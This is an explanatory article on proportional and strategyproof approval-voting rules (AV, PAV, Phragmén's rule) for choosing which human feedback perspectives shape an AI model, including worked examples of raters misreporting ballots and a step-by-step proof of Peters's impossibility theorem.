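# Proportional and strategyproof approval voting for choosing the human feedback that shapes an AI model

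## Approval ballots and the choice of feedback perspectives

In approval voting, each person marks every option they find acceptable. When a vote fills several places at once, the result depends heavily on the rule that turns those marks into winners. Proportional rules give minorities places roughly in line with their numbers. Under a strategyproof rule, nobody can get a better result by misreporting which options they accept. Such rules are studied in social choice theory, a field shared by economists and computer scientists that long focused on parliaments, boards and juries. Companies that train AI language models now face a similar problem, because many people have conflicting views on how a model should behave and only some of those views can shape its training.

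A developer would like a rule that is both proportional and strategyproof, but Peters (2021) proved in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* that no rule can in general be both when there are three or more places to fill.

### How human feedback reaches a model

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text and then adjust its behaviour using human judgements, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see a prompt with two possible answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second neural network that gives higher scores to the kind of answer raters tended to pick. A learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly.

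The standard method of fitting a reward model assumes that every rater's choices reflect one true scale of quality, apart from random error. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters firmly want a direct opinion on some moral question, and 40 just as firmly want both sides laid out. In the pooled data, the direct answer wins 60% of comparisons. It would also win 60% if all 100 raters leaned slightly towards it, each picking it six times in ten. The reward model does not distinguish between these cases. It scores the direct answer higher in both, and the more strongly training favours high scores, the less the 40 get of what they want. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (Halpern, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the end point as "preference collapse", an extreme lack of variety in the model's outputs.

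Pooling is itself a voting rule, though few developers choose it deliberately. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) identifies the rule as the Borda count, in which an option earns one point for each option that a voter ranks below it. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should decide deliberately, as an election designer would, who gives feedback, in what form, and how the answers are combined. They expect this to make the system fairer and more widely accepted, and to improve its answers on matters of fact, since a varied group is less likely to miss something important. Combining conflicting views may still yield incoherent behaviour, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Conitzer and colleagues grant this, and reply that social choice theory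 has studied such failures for seventy years. That seems right, but theirs is a position paper, and it contains no experiment in which a better voting rule produced a better model.

### What could fill a seat

Here, a participant is a rater or stakeholder who casts a ballot, and a perspective is an option that can be chosen to shape the model. In the voting literature, participants are called "voters" and perspectives are called "candidates". Participants vote to select a committee of exactly k perspectives, and each place on the committee is a seat.

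A perspective might be a group of raters. Conitzer and colleagues suggest letting stakeholders elect the people who will give feedback, using a procedure that makes the panel proportional, with each seat representing a share of the labelling work.

A seat might also be a written principle. In constitutional AI, a method from the developer Anthropic, an AI model does much of the judging by comparing answers against a list of such principles. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) treats choosing the principles as picking K from a larger pool. However, its procedure adds whichever principle most improves the accuracy of a majority vote among those chosen, and this criterion doesn't reserve a place for a minority.

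Or the perspective might be a whole reward model. Instead of one pooled reward model a developer can train several, each fitted to a different outlook, and let them vote on answers like a jury. One for every person on earth would cost far too much, so a few have to stand in for many. Halpern and colleagues study this compression directly. Their input is n rankings of possible answers, one per rater, and their output is k rankings, which need not match any individual's. They define three ways for the output to be faithful:

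- If at least t · n/k raters place an answer among their top ℓ, then at least t of the k output rankings do too (positional proportionality).
- If at least t · n/k raters have the same set of answers at the top, in whatever order, then at least t output rankings have that set at the top (proportionality for solid coalitions).
- If at least t · n/k raters prefer answer A to answer B, then at least t output rankings put A above B (pairwise proportionality).

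Fast algorithms can always achieve either of the first two. Pairwise proportionality, the closest of the three to what RLHF collects, can be impossible whenever there are at least two output rankings (k) and at least k + 2 raters (n). The counterexample for four raters and two output rankings is intricate and needs 24 answers. A computer search with up to seven answers found no failures, so they may be rare in practice. These results assume that raters submit honest rankings, and Halpern and colleagues do not examine what a rater could gain by submitting a false one.

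Approval ballots take less mental effort than rankings, which Lackner and Skowron (2022) count as a main advantage in *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*. This would probably matter to a participant facing 200 draft principles. However, approval ballots collect less information. A blank next to a principle can mean indifference or strong objection, and participants can't indicate that two principles only make sense together.

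A developer could use the ballots in three ways. It could select k perspectives once and train on those, and most of the theory is about this case. It could instead use the ballots to decide each training prompt in turn, so that a fifth of the participants might get their way on about a fifth of the contested prompts. Or it could give each perspective a share of influence, such as 60% and 40% of the training examples. Conitzer and colleagues mention an idea related to this last one, in which the collective choice is a set of probabilities over answers, since any single answer to a controversial question leaves something out. Peters's theorem is about selecting a fixed number of perspectives, and whether it also applies to prompts or shares needs a separate argument.

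### Public input so far

The best-documented attempt to let the public write a model's principles is a joint project of Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024). The project recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography. They contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes of agree, disagree or pass on them. Moderators removed duplicates and off-topic entries, leaving 275 statements.

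An algorithm then sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated rates of agreement in the two groups, a measure called group-aware consensus. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's existing constitution, and trained a model on the result. This model did better than one trained on Anthropic's constitution in all nine categories of a standard test of social bias, and about as well in mathematics and language.

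This was close to a committee election with k = 95, but the rule was not proportional. The cut-off score was 0.723. Since the score is a product, a statement with unanimous support in one group still needed 72.3% agreement in the other. Each group in effect had a veto, which protects a minority from principles it rejects but does not give it a principle of its own. The loss may have been small in this case because people mostly agreed. On the median statement, the gap between agreement and disagreement was 75 percentage points. On a more divisive subject, the same rule would leave out principles that mattered to only one side.

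OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a looser process. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of a set of prompts. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Where they differed, researchers drafted changes, and internal reviewers adopted some, deferred some and rejected others. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared. It left disagreement among them, which a proportional rule is designed to handle, to later research. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced OpenAI's newest version of the rules in October 2026, which groups them around five underlying values.

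No developer appears to have used Proportional Approval Voting (PAV) or Phragmén's rule, the two best-known proportional rules for approval ballots, to decide what shapes a model. PAV gives less weight to each additional seat a participant gets. Under Phragmén's rule, everyone earns credit at the same rate, and a perspective's supporters spend their combined credit on its seat.

*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026), from Meta's FAIR laboratory and several universities, is the closest work. It considers a model that answers a contentious question by consulting simulated people, perhaps 10 from a pool of 1,000, and blending their replies. The basic rule for choosing k replies gives each of the n people in the pool a budget of 1. A reply is chosen as soon as the people who rate it above a threshold have n/k left between them, and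 they pay that amount. The threshold starts high and falls until k replies have been chosen. Large groups with similar tastes provably get their share of the chosen replies. The rule is proportional and related to Phragmén's, but it is applied when the model answers, not during training, and it uses estimates of what people would like instead of ballots.

Older work started from real people's opinions. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) treated written statements as the candidates and agreement as approval, and looked for a proportional slate. According to a sequel, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), the method produced five statements to represent what Americans think about chatbot personalisation. These statements summarised opinion, and no model was trained on them.

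### Four participants out of nine

In one example, nine participants vote to fill three seats. Five approve a, b and c, which could be "answer directly", "avoid needless caveats" and "give an opinion when asked". The other four approve only d, which could be "treat religious belief with respect".

Approval Voting (AV) selects the k perspectives with the most approvals. Here a, b and c have five each and d has four, so AV selects abc. Five of the nine participants get everything they asked for, and the other four get nothing. Perspectives a, b and c are also nearly the same idea. A majority that splits one concern into three sentences gets three seats for it. Similarly, *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* found that selecting principles purely by their individual scores produced constitutions with several very similar principles.

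The usual minimum size for a group to complain is the quota, n/k, the number of participants per seat. In the example, the quota is 9/3 = 3, so the four supporters of d are more than enough.

The example is also a party-list profile. A profile is the list of everyone's ballots, and it is party-list if any two ballots are either identical or have nothing in common, as though each participant had voted for one party's whole list. On such profiles, Peters requires only that if at least a quota of participants approve c and nothing else, and nobody outside that group approves c, then c must be on the committee. This condition, minimal proportionality, is hard to object to, since the group has no internal disagreements, only c can satisfy it, and no outsider approves c. AV fails even this condition in the example, because it leaves out d.

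Real ballots overlap, and the stronger conditions apply to any profile of ballots. Justified representation (JR) requires that when a quota of participants all approve some common perspective, at least one of them approves a perspective on the committee, though not necessarily the one they share. JR can leave large groups underrepresented. If six of nine participants approve a, b and c, and the other three approve d, e and f, the committee {a, d, e} satisfies JR even though two thirds of the participants get only one of the three seats.

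Proportional justified representation (PJR) closes that gap. For every whole number ℓ up to k, if a group of at least ℓ · n/k participants all approve the same ℓ perspectives, the committee must include at least ℓ perspectives that someone in the group approves. The six participants make up two quotas, so they are due two seats, and the committee ade fails PJR.

PJR is weak because it counts a seat toward a group's share if anyone in the group approves it. Suppose there are four participants and two seats, with ballots abc, abc, abd and abd. Everyone approves a and b, so the committee ab would give each participant two approved seats. But PJR also permits the committee cd, because the four between them approve both c and d, though each participant approves only one of them. Extended justified representation (EJR) rules this out by requiring that at least one member of the group personally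 approves ℓ of the seats.

Each condition implies the ones before it. According to Peters, PAV satisfies all of them, Phragmén's rule satisfies every condition up to PJR but not EJR, and AV satisfies none.

All of these conditions guarantee representation only to groups that reach the quota, so a committee can meet them all and still look lopsided. Lackner and Skowron give an example with 100 participants and three seats, in which 66 approve a, b and c, 33 approve d, and one approves e. AV again selects abc, which leaves 34 people without a candidate they approve. But the quota is 33⅓, so the 33 who approve d are too few, and abc violates none of the conditions, not even EJR. If the last participant had approved d instead of e, every one of the conditions would have required d.

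### What counts as gaining from a false ballot

Conitzer and colleagues illustrate strategic feedback with an example in which three raters score an answer from 0 to 10 and the developer uses the average. Two raters give it a 6. The third thinks it deserves a 3, which would make the average 5. By reporting 0 instead, this rater lowers the average to 4, closer to the 3 they believe in. If the developer used the median, the result would be 6 either way, so exaggerating would have no effect.

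It is less obvious what "better" means for committees, because an approval ballot does not rank them. Peters defines several versions of strategyproofness, all of which concern one participant changing their ballot while everyone else's stays the same.

The most demanding version of strategyproofness requires that a false ballot never produce a committee with more perspectives that the participant truly approves than an honest ballot would. This also covers participants who want to keep out perspectives they dislike, because the committee size k is fixed and each additional approved perspective leaves one fewer seat for an unapproved one.

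Counting approved perspectives assumes that a participant values them all equally. Suppose a participant approves a, b and c, and their honest ballot leads to a committee with only a from that list. If a false ballot replaces a with b and c, the committee has one more perspective they approve, but they may prefer the old committee because they like a best. If the false ballot adds b and keeps a, they gain an approved perspective without losing one. A weaker version of strategyproofness therefore forbids only the second kind of gain, where the new committee keeps all the truly approved perspectives from the old one and adds at least one more.

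The weakest version keeps that strict idea of a gain and also limits how a participant can lie. They may leave truly approved perspectives off the ballot, but may not add any they do not accept. A rule meets this version if leaving perspectives off never wins the participant an extra approved seat at no loss. This is a minimal requirement, and any rule that meets either of the stronger versions also meets it.

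AV, with ties broken in a fixed order, meets the most demanding version of strategyproofness, because approving an unwanted perspective can only help it onto the committee and dropping a wanted one can only hurt its chances. PAV and Phragmén's rule fail even the weakest version. Peters's theorem shows that no rule can satisfy this weakest version together with minimal proportionality and a mild requirement not to seat perspectives that nobody approves. Strengthening either strategyproofness or proportionality therefore cannot avoid the conflict.

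## How the three rules select, and why dropping an approval can pay

The arithmetic that wins seats for minorities under PAV and Phragmén's rule also gives participants a reason to leave acceptable perspectives off the ballot. Both rules date from the 1890s, when Sweden was about to introduce universal suffrage. Swedish conservatives expected to become a minority and so pushed for proportional representation, as Peters and Skowron recount in *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism* (2019). The mathematician Edvard Phragmén proposed his rule in 1894, and the Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele responded a year later with PAV, which belongs to a family of rules.

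### Approval Voting and the Thiele family

AV seats the k perspectives with the most approvals, breaking ties by a fixed order such as alphabetical. A perspective's count depends only on its own approvals, even if its supporters already have every other seat. *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2026) describes AV as choosing individually excellent candidates and suggests it for picking the finalists of a competition.

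Scoring whole committees gives the same result. Each participant contributes one point for every seat they approve, and the committee with the most points wins. Thiele's idea was to let the second, third and later seats count for something other than a full point. A Thiele rule is a list of weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on. A participant who approves r of the seats contributes w₁ + … + wᵣ, and the committee with the highest total wins. AV has the weights 1, 1, 1, … and PAV has 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, so the PAV score of a committee W is

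score(W) = sum over all participants i of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/rᵢ),

where rᵢ is the number of perspectives in W that participant i approves. Someone who approves none of them contributes 0. At the far end of the family is the Chamberlin–Courant rule, with weights 1, 0, 0, …, which counts only whether a participant has any approved seat at all. Weights that fall more slowly than PAV's give rules between PAV and AV.

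In the earlier example with nine participants and three seats, five participants approve a, b and c, and four approve only d. The committee abc has a PAV score of 5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) ≈ 9.17. The committee abd scores 5 × (1 + 1/2) + 4 × 1 = 11.5 and ties for the win with acd and bcd, since a, b and c have the same supporters. Giving the four their first seat adds 4 to the score, more than the 5/3 from giving the five a third seat.

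The same comparison explains the choice of 1/2, 1/3 and so on. When the ballots split into separate parties, giving another seat to a party with v supporters and s seats adds v/(s + 1) to the score. Giving each seat to the party with the largest such ratio is the D'Hondt method, a standard way of dividing parliamentary seats among parties. With 100 seats and parties of 30%, 30% and 40%, it gives them 30, 30 and 40 seats. Peters and Skowron note that no other weights reproduce this division, once the rounding method is also fixed.

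### Phragmén's rule as a set of accounts

Under Phragmén's rule, each participant starts with no credit and earns it at a rate of 1 per unit of time. A seat costs 1 credit. As soon as the supporters of an unselected perspective together hold 1 credit, that perspective gets a seat and its supporters' balances drop to zero. Everyone else keeps their credit. This repeats until k seats are full.

A participant's balance is just the time since they last paid for something. A perspective with N supporters therefore becomes affordable at time

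t = (1 + the sum of the times at which its supporters last paid) / N,

counting 0 for supporters who have never paid. At each step the perspective with the smallest t gets the seat. Brill, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *Phragmén's Voting Methods and Justified Representation*, work with an equivalent version that Phragmén published in 1899. There, each seat is a load of 1 that its supporters carry together, and each step adds the perspective that keeps the heaviest individual load as small as possible.

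With the same nine participants, the five who approve a and b can afford a at time 1/5. The four who approve d can afford it at time 1/4, so d gets the second seat. At time 2/5 the five have saved enough to buy b, which completes the committee abd.

Brill and colleagues report that Swedish parliamentary elections have used variants of both rules to distribute seats within parties, and that a version of one of Phragmén's methods still has a minor role in Swedish election law. Some blockchains use his sequential rule to choose validators, the members who confirm transactions.

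Phragmén's rule is practical for a developer because it is fast, needing only one pass through the perspectives for each seat. Finding the PAV winner is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it quickly on every input unless P = NP. There are more than 10²⁷ ways to choose 20 of 200 draft principles, too many to check one by one. Sequential PAV is a shortcut that adds one perspective at a time, always the one that raises the score most, but with six or more seats it can fail even JR.

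The other advantage of Phragmén's rule is that adding a seat never removes an earlier choice, as it can under PAV. In an example from Lackner and Skowron's textbook, 23 participants cast these ballots: three approve ab, six ad, four only b, five only c, and five cd. With one seat to fill, PAV selects d, which has 11 approvals. With two seats, it selects ac, which scores 19, while the best committee that includes d scores 18.5. A developer who had trained one reward model on d and then got funding for a second would have to discard the first.

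### Why the proportional rules meet their guarantees

Lackner and Skowron's textbook gives a short proof that PAV meets EJR, and therefore JR and PJR. Suppose that at least ℓ · n/k participants all approve the same ℓ perspectives, but each has fewer than ℓ approved perspectives on the committee, which EJR forbids. Then at least one of the shared perspectives is missing from the committee. Adding it as an extra member raises the score by at least n/k, because each person in the group contributes at least 1/ℓ more.

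The committee now has one member too many, so one must be removed. A participant with r approved members loses 1/r if any one of them is removed, so that participant's losses from removing each member in turn add up to at most 1. Over all n participants, these losses add up to at most n, so at least one of the k + 1 members can be removed with a loss of at most n/(k + 1). That is less than the n/k just gained. The swap therefore produces a committee of the right size with a higher score, so the original cannot have been the PAV winner.

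Brill and colleagues proved that Phragmén's rule meets JR and PJR, and the accounts show why. By time k/n, the participants have earned k in total, so the committee cannot fill before then. A group of ℓ · n/k participants has by then earned ℓ. If fewer than ℓ seats had gone to perspectives that anyone in the group approves, the group would have spent at most ℓ − 1 and would still hold at least 1, enough to buy another of the perspectives its members share.

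This argument concerns the group's spending, some of which may go to perspectives that only a few of its members approve. Every member can then end up with fewer than ℓ approved seats, so the rule fails EJR.

### Equal satisfaction or equal influence

Peters and Skowron argue that PAV and Phragmén's rule pursue different kinds of proportionality, and that JR, PJR and EJR measure only one of them, so we can't conclude from these axioms alone that PAV is more proportional. PAV spreads satisfaction, meaning the number of approved seats each participant has, while Phragmén's rule spreads influence, meaning the credit each participant can spend.

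Their example has six participants and 12 seats. Three participants approve the same three perspectives, and each also approves one of their own. The other three each approve three perspectives that nobody else does.

PAV seats the three shared perspectives and all nine that belong to the loners, so everyone has three approved seats. Under Phragmén's rule, the three who agree each pay a third of a credit for every shared perspective and have enough credit left for their individual ones too. They end up with four approved seats each and the loners with two, and every participant has spent exactly 2. Summed over participants, the approved seats total 18 under both rules. PAV divides them evenly, but the three who agree then decide only a quarter of the committee, despite being half the participants, because each shared seat counts for all three of them.

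Phragmén objected to PAV on these grounds in 1899. In Peters and Skowron's adaptation of his example, 3,000 participants approve a and four perspectives b₁ to b₄, 1,000 approve a and four perspectives c₁ to c₄, and there are five seats. Phragmén's rule selects a, three of the b's and one c. That committee has a PAV score of 7,750, but a with all four b's scores 7,850, so PAV selects the latter and the smaller group gets only a, which everyone approved. Phragmén thought this a very serious flaw because it punishes a minority for agreeing with the majority about anything.

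The effect grows with the amount of agreement. Suppose the same two groups shared ten perspectives instead of one, each had a longer list of its own, and there were more seats to fill. After the ten shared seats, PAV would give the larger group 22 seats of its own before the smaller group got its first. Phragmén's rule would divide the remaining seats between the groups about three to one. This matters for choosing a model's principles because participants in Anthropic's public-input project agreed on most statements. If a developer expects many consensus principles and wants the remaining seats to reflect the disagreements, Phragmén's rule looks like the better choice.

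The 1,000 participants also have an obvious remedy. If just over 200 of them left *a* off their ballots, PAV would select *a*, three *b*'s and one *c*. Everyone else's approvals would still secure a seat for *a*, and the smaller group would gain a perspective of its own. This takes a coordinated group here, but one person can be enough in a smaller election.

### One false ballot among five

Peters's example for PAV, with five participants and three seats, also works for Phragmén's rule. Three participants approve abc and two approve abd. In the false version, the last participant reports only d. The table shows the approval counts for AV, the scores of the two leading committees for PAV, and when each perspective becomes affordable under Phragmén's rule.

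| Rule | All five ballots honest | Last participant reports only d |
|---|---|---|
| AV | a 5, b 5, c 3, d 2: selects abc | a 4, b 4, c 3, d 2: selects abc |
| PAV | abc 8.50, abd 8.17: selects abc | abc 7.00, abd 7.33: selects abd |
| Phragmén's rule | a at 1/5, b at 2/5, c at 11/15 (d would follow at 9/10): selects abc | a at 1/4, b at 1/2, d at 0.75 (c would follow at 0.83): selects abd |

The last participant truly approves a, b and d. Under either proportional rule, two of these win seats if the participant votes honestly, and all three win if they cast the false ballot. The third seat would otherwise have gone to c, which three participants wanted. The two participants who approve d are two fifths of the total and already approved two of the three winners under honest voting, so the false ballot doesn't correct any unfairness.

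Under PAV, the other four participants' ballots give abc 7 and abd 6.33, so abd is behind by 2/3 without the last participant's ballot. An honest ballot adds 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 to abd and 1 + 1/2 to abc, which narrows the gap by only 1/3. Leaving a off the ballot narrows it by 1/2, which is still not enough. Leaving off both a and b adds 1 to abd and nothing to abc, so d gets the seat. The false ballot works because PAV counts a perspective for a full point when it is a participant's only approved seat, but for only a third of a point when it is their third.

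Under Phragmén's rule, the last participant gains by leaving the other four to pay for a and b. If the last participant votes honestly, they pay 1/5 towards each and have nothing left at time 2/5. If they leave a and b off their ballot, the other four each pay 1/4 towards each candidate, and at time 1/2 the last participant still has half a unit, which is half the price of d. Here too, dropping only one of the two would not have been enough. This is usually called free-riding, a term that is almost literal under Phragmén's rule.

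Members of the majority can also gain by dropping approvals. Lackner and Skowron (2018), in *Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules and Strategic Voting*, add a sixth participant who approves a, d, e and f. Under PAV, abd now beats abc by 9.67 to 9.50, but if one of the three supporters of c reports only c, abc wins by 8.67 to 8.17.

AV offers no such reward, because an approval for d is worth one point whatever else is on the ballot. Taking a and b off the last participant's ballot lowers their counts from 5 to 4 and leaves d at 2. If the race had been closer and d had replaced a on the committee, the participant would only have swapped one approved candidate for another.

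There are two qualifications. First, ties must be broken by a fixed order of perspectives, since Lackner and Skowron show that breaking them by an order of whole committees can let a voter gain by lying, even under AV. The second matters more in practice. Even under AV, a voter who accepts both a and b but much prefers a has good reason to leave b off the ballot when the two are competing for the last seat. Feedback on a model's behaviour probably involves many preferences of this kind.

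Dropping an approval is also risky. The last participant in the example could safely drop a and b because four others approved them, but needed to know about those approvals. *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (2023) simulated 1,000 elections in which groups decide a series of issues, and found cases where free-riding left the free-rider worse off. *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (2026) examines how many other ballots a participant can know while dropping an approval under PAV remains risky.

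### How often a false ballot pays

*Computational Aspects of Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (2014) had already proved that PAV and its sequential version are not strategyproof. Such a proof needs only one profile in which a participant gains by misreporting, and these profiles might be rare, so Lackner and Skowron measured how common they are. For each experiment, they generated 1,000 random profiles with 24 participants, eight perspectives and four seats. Each participant approved two perspectives in one experiment and three in another, with every ballot of that size equally likely.

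For each profile, they checked whether any participant could gain by submitting a false ballot while the other 23 stayed honest. Several committees often tie, so they compared sets of winning committees. A false ballot counted as a gain if, for some number ℓ, it raised the share of winning committees with at least ℓ members the participant truly approved of, and it did not lower that share for any ℓ.

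| Rule | Manipulable profiles, two approvals each | Manipulable profiles, three approvals each |
|---|---|---|
| AV | 0% | 0% |
| Phragmén's rule | 65.9% | 84.8% |
| Sequential PAV | 68.3% | 79.6% |
| PAV | 70.8% | 81.1% |
| Chamberlin–Courant | 95.4% | 100% |

So the opportunity is common, at least in small elections. Neither PAV nor Phragmén's rule is clearly better on these figures, since Phragmén's rule does slightly better with two approvals and slightly worse with three.

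The 70% figure is the share of profiles in which at least one of the 24 participants could gain by lying, not the chance that a given rater could. Finding the right false ballot may also require knowing all the others. Lackner and Skowron point out that their test is strict. Removing one unfavourable committee from a set of tied winners counts as a gain, and small elections have many ties. With 1,000 participants, a single ballot should decide the result much less often, although the experiments did not vary the number of participants. They also used ballots with no structure, whereas real participants fall into camps, and it isn't obvious whether that makes free-riding easier or harder.

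The ordering of the rules is more informative than the percentages. AV counts each of a participant's approved seats equally, Chamberlin–Courant counts only the first, and the proportional rules fall in between, both in their weights and in how often someone can manipulate them. Lackner and Skowron tested this pattern with a series of Thiele rules in which each approved seat counts 1/p as much as the one before. At p = 1 the rule is AV, and as p grows it approaches Chamberlin–Courant. With 24 participants, six perspectives and three seats, the share of manipulable profiles rose with p, apart from small fluctuations.

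They also proved that, within a large class of rules, AV is the only one that is strategyproof in the sense of the experiments, apart from the trivial rule that declares every committee a winner. The class contains every rule that adds up a score from each ballot, where the score depends only on how many seats go to perspectives the participant approves and how many perspectives are on the ballot. This includes all the Thiele rules.

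The main step of the proof generalizes the five-participant example. It starts with a Thiele rule under which a participant's next approved seat counts for less than the one before it, and with two committees that differ in a single member. One participant approves that member of the first committee but not its replacement in the second. Other ballots are added until the two committees are exactly tied and no third committee can catch up. If the participant then withdraws approval from a perspective that both committees contain, both lose points, but the second loses more because the participant had fewer approved seats there, so the lost seat counted for more. The first committee now wins outright. If later seats counted for more instead of less, falsely approving a shared perspective would have the same effect. Only AV, which gives every approved seat equal weight, leaves nothing to gain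 from either change.

This class excludes Phragmén's rule, which does not work by adding up scores, and it also excludes some strategyproof rules. Lackner and Skowron mention one that divides participants and perspectives into districts in advance and uses AV to fill a set number of seats in each. A developer could do this by country or language, and no participant would gain by misreporting which perspectives they accept. But districts only protect the groups that the developer chose to separate, and a minority spread across all of them could still win no seats.

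## The proof that no rule is both proportional and strategyproof

Lackner and Skowron's result about AV covers only rules that add up a score from each ballot. It leaves open whether a rule built another way could be proportional and still give nobody a reason to drop approvals. Peters answered that question with a theorem about every possible rule.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers elections in which voters strictly rank the options and choose a single winner. Under every non-trivial rule for such elections, a voter can sometimes get a better result by lying about their preferences. But AV, which uses approval ballots, is strategyproof, so the case of proportional committees needed its own proof.

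### What the theorem says

Suppose there are at least three seats (k ≥ 3), the number of participants n is a multiple of k, and there are at least k + 1 perspectives. Then no rule that returns exactly one committee for every profile can meet all of these conditions:

- **Weak efficiency.** If at least k perspectives have an approval from someone, no perspective without any approvals gets a seat.
- **Minimal proportionality.** If the profile is party-list and at least n/k participants approve only c, then c gets a seat.
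- **Strategyproofness against dropping.** Dropping approvals never wins a participant an extra approved seat at no loss. In symbols, if they truly approve the set A and dropping changes the committee from W to W′, then W ∩ A ⊊ W′ ∩ A never holds.

The theorem covers an election with 1,000 participants and 20 seats, whether there are 21 draft principles or 200. Its limits on k and n matter, because some small elections outside them have a rule that meets all the conditions.

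Because JR implies minimal proportionality, the theorem also means that no efficient rule that meets JR can be strategyproof.

Peters proves the theorem for the smallest possible election, with three participants, four perspectives and three seats, and then shows that a proportional and strategyproof rule for any larger election would yield one for that election.

### A lemma about overlapping ballots

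Minimal proportionality applies only to party-list profiles. In the profile (ab, ac, d), participant 1 approves a and b, participant 2 approves a and c, and participant 3 approves only d. Minimal proportionality does not apply here because the first two ballots overlap without being identical. A short lemma extends the requirement to such profiles.

In the lemma, there are exactly k + 1 perspectives, so every committee leaves out exactly one. Under any rule that satisfies minimal proportionality and strategyproofness, if at least n/k participants approve only perspective c and nobody else approves c, then c gets a seat, however much the other ballots overlap.

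To prove it, we first replace the ballot of everyone outside the c group with the full list of the other k perspectives. There are now just two parties, so c must have a seat, which leaves only k − 1 seats for the other perspectives. We then restore these people's real ballots one at a time. Each real ballot is a subset of the full list, so each step either removes approvals or changes nothing.

Suppose c lost its seat after one of these changes. The committee would then consist of exactly the other k perspectives. A participant who truly approved the full list would have increased their approved seats from k − 1 to k by dropping approvals, which strategyproofness forbids. So c keeps its seat through every change, including the last one, which restores the original profile.

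Nobody in the original profile approved the full list, but the proof still holds because a strategyproof rule must prevent participants from gaining by dropping approvals, whatever their true ballots are.

### Three participants, four perspectives, three seats

With three participants and three seats, the quota is 1. If a participant approves only one perspective and nobody else approves it, that perspective is therefore guaranteed a seat.

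The proof starts from the profile (ab, c, d). Minimal proportionality requires that c and d get seats, and the remaining seat goes to a or b. Nothing so far distinguishes a from b, so we can assume the rule selects acd. If it selects bcd instead, we swap the names a and b in the rest of the proof.

From here the ballots change one at a time, and two kinds of change alternate.

Sometimes a participant who approves a single perspective adds another that already has a seat. For instance, participant 2 changes their ballot from c to ac, which makes the profile (ab, ac, d). By the lemma, d has a seat. If a or c lost its seat, participant 2, whose true ballot is now ac, could report only c. That would bring back the profile (ab, c, d) and the committee acd, which contains both a and c. A strategyproof rule can't reward this misreport, so the committee must still be acd, with b left out.

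In other steps, a participant approves two perspectives, only one of which has a seat, and drops that one from the ballot. Participant 1 now changes their ballot from ab to b, which makes the profile (b, ac, d). This is a party-list profile, so proportionality requires seats for b and d, and the last seat goes to a or c. If it went to a, participant 1 would have gained b and kept a by dropping a from the ballot. Strategyproofness rules this out, so the last seat goes to c and the committee is bcd.

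The table shows the full sequence of these changes. Its fourth column lists the perspectives that minimal proportionality or the lemma guarantees a seat, before any further use of strategyproofness.

| Row | Ballots of participants 1, 2 and 3 | Change from the row above | Certain of a seat | Committee | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ab, c, d | (start) | c, d | acd (assumed) | b |
| 2 | ab, ac, d | 2 adds a | d | acd | b |
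| 3 | b, ac, d | 1 drops a | b, d | bcd | a |
| 4 | b, ac, cd | 3 adds c | b | bcd | a |
| 5 | b, a, cd | 2 drops c | a, b | abd | c |
| 6 | b, ad, cd | 2 adds d | b | abd | c |
| 7 | b, ad, c | 3 drops d | b, c | abc | d |
| 8 | b, ad, ac | 3 adds a | b | abc | d |
| 9 | b, d, ac | 2 drops a | b, d | bcd | a |
| 10 | b, cd, ac | 2 adds c | b | bcd | a |
| 11 | b, cd, a | 3 drops c | a, b | abd | c |
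| 12 | b, cd, ad | 3 adds d | b | abd | c |
| 13 | b, c, ad | 2 drops d | b, c | abc | d |
| 14 | ab, c, ad | 1 adds a | c | abc | d |
| 15 | ab, c, d | 3 drops a | c, d | bcd | a |

Rows 1 and 15 have the same ballots but different committees, and a rule returns only one committee per profile. That is the contradiction.

In the last change, participant 3 gains by misreporting. They truly approve a and d in row 14, but the committee abc contains only a of the two. If they report just d, the ballots become those of row 1, where we assumed that the rule selects acd, which contains both. To prevent this, the rule would have to select bcd in row 1, which contradicts that assumption.

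The last column summarizes the argument most briefly. Each time someone drops a perspective, the rule has to leave that perspective out. After seven drops, the ballots are the same as at the start, but the rule leaves out *a* instead of *b*.

The starting profile matters because the rule must choose between a and b even though the ballots give no reason to prefer either. Peters remarked in a talk about the theorem that the proof exploits this "awkward resoluteness". In *Analysing Irresolute Multiwinner Voting Rules with Approval Ballots via SAT Solving*, Kluiving, de Vries and colleagues took up the separate question of whether a rule could avoid the impossibility by declaring a tie.

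When ties are broken alphabetically, the familiar rules fail in rows 1 and 2. In row 1, all four perspectives have one approval, so AV selects abc and leaves out d, although participant 3, who approves d, is a full quota. PAV selects acd in row 1, as the proof assumes, but in row 2 it scores both abd and acd at 3.5 and picks abd. Participant 2, who approves a and c, then gets only one approved perspective, but could have got both by leaving a off the ballot. Phragmén's rule also fails in row 2. After it has chosen a and d, the supporters of b and the supporters of c can pay at the same moment, and the tie-break selects b.

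A better tie-break would fix row 2 for PAV and Phragmén's rule, but the failure would move to another row. Both rules always give seats to the perspectives in the fourth column, so the rest of the argument still applies to them.

### From three participants to a thousand

The last step extends the result to larger elections. Suppose someone had a rule that met all the conditions for 1,000 participants, 200 draft principles and 20 seats. We could use it to build rules for smaller and smaller elections, each still meeting minimal proportionality and strategyproofness, until we reached the election in the table, where no such rule exists.

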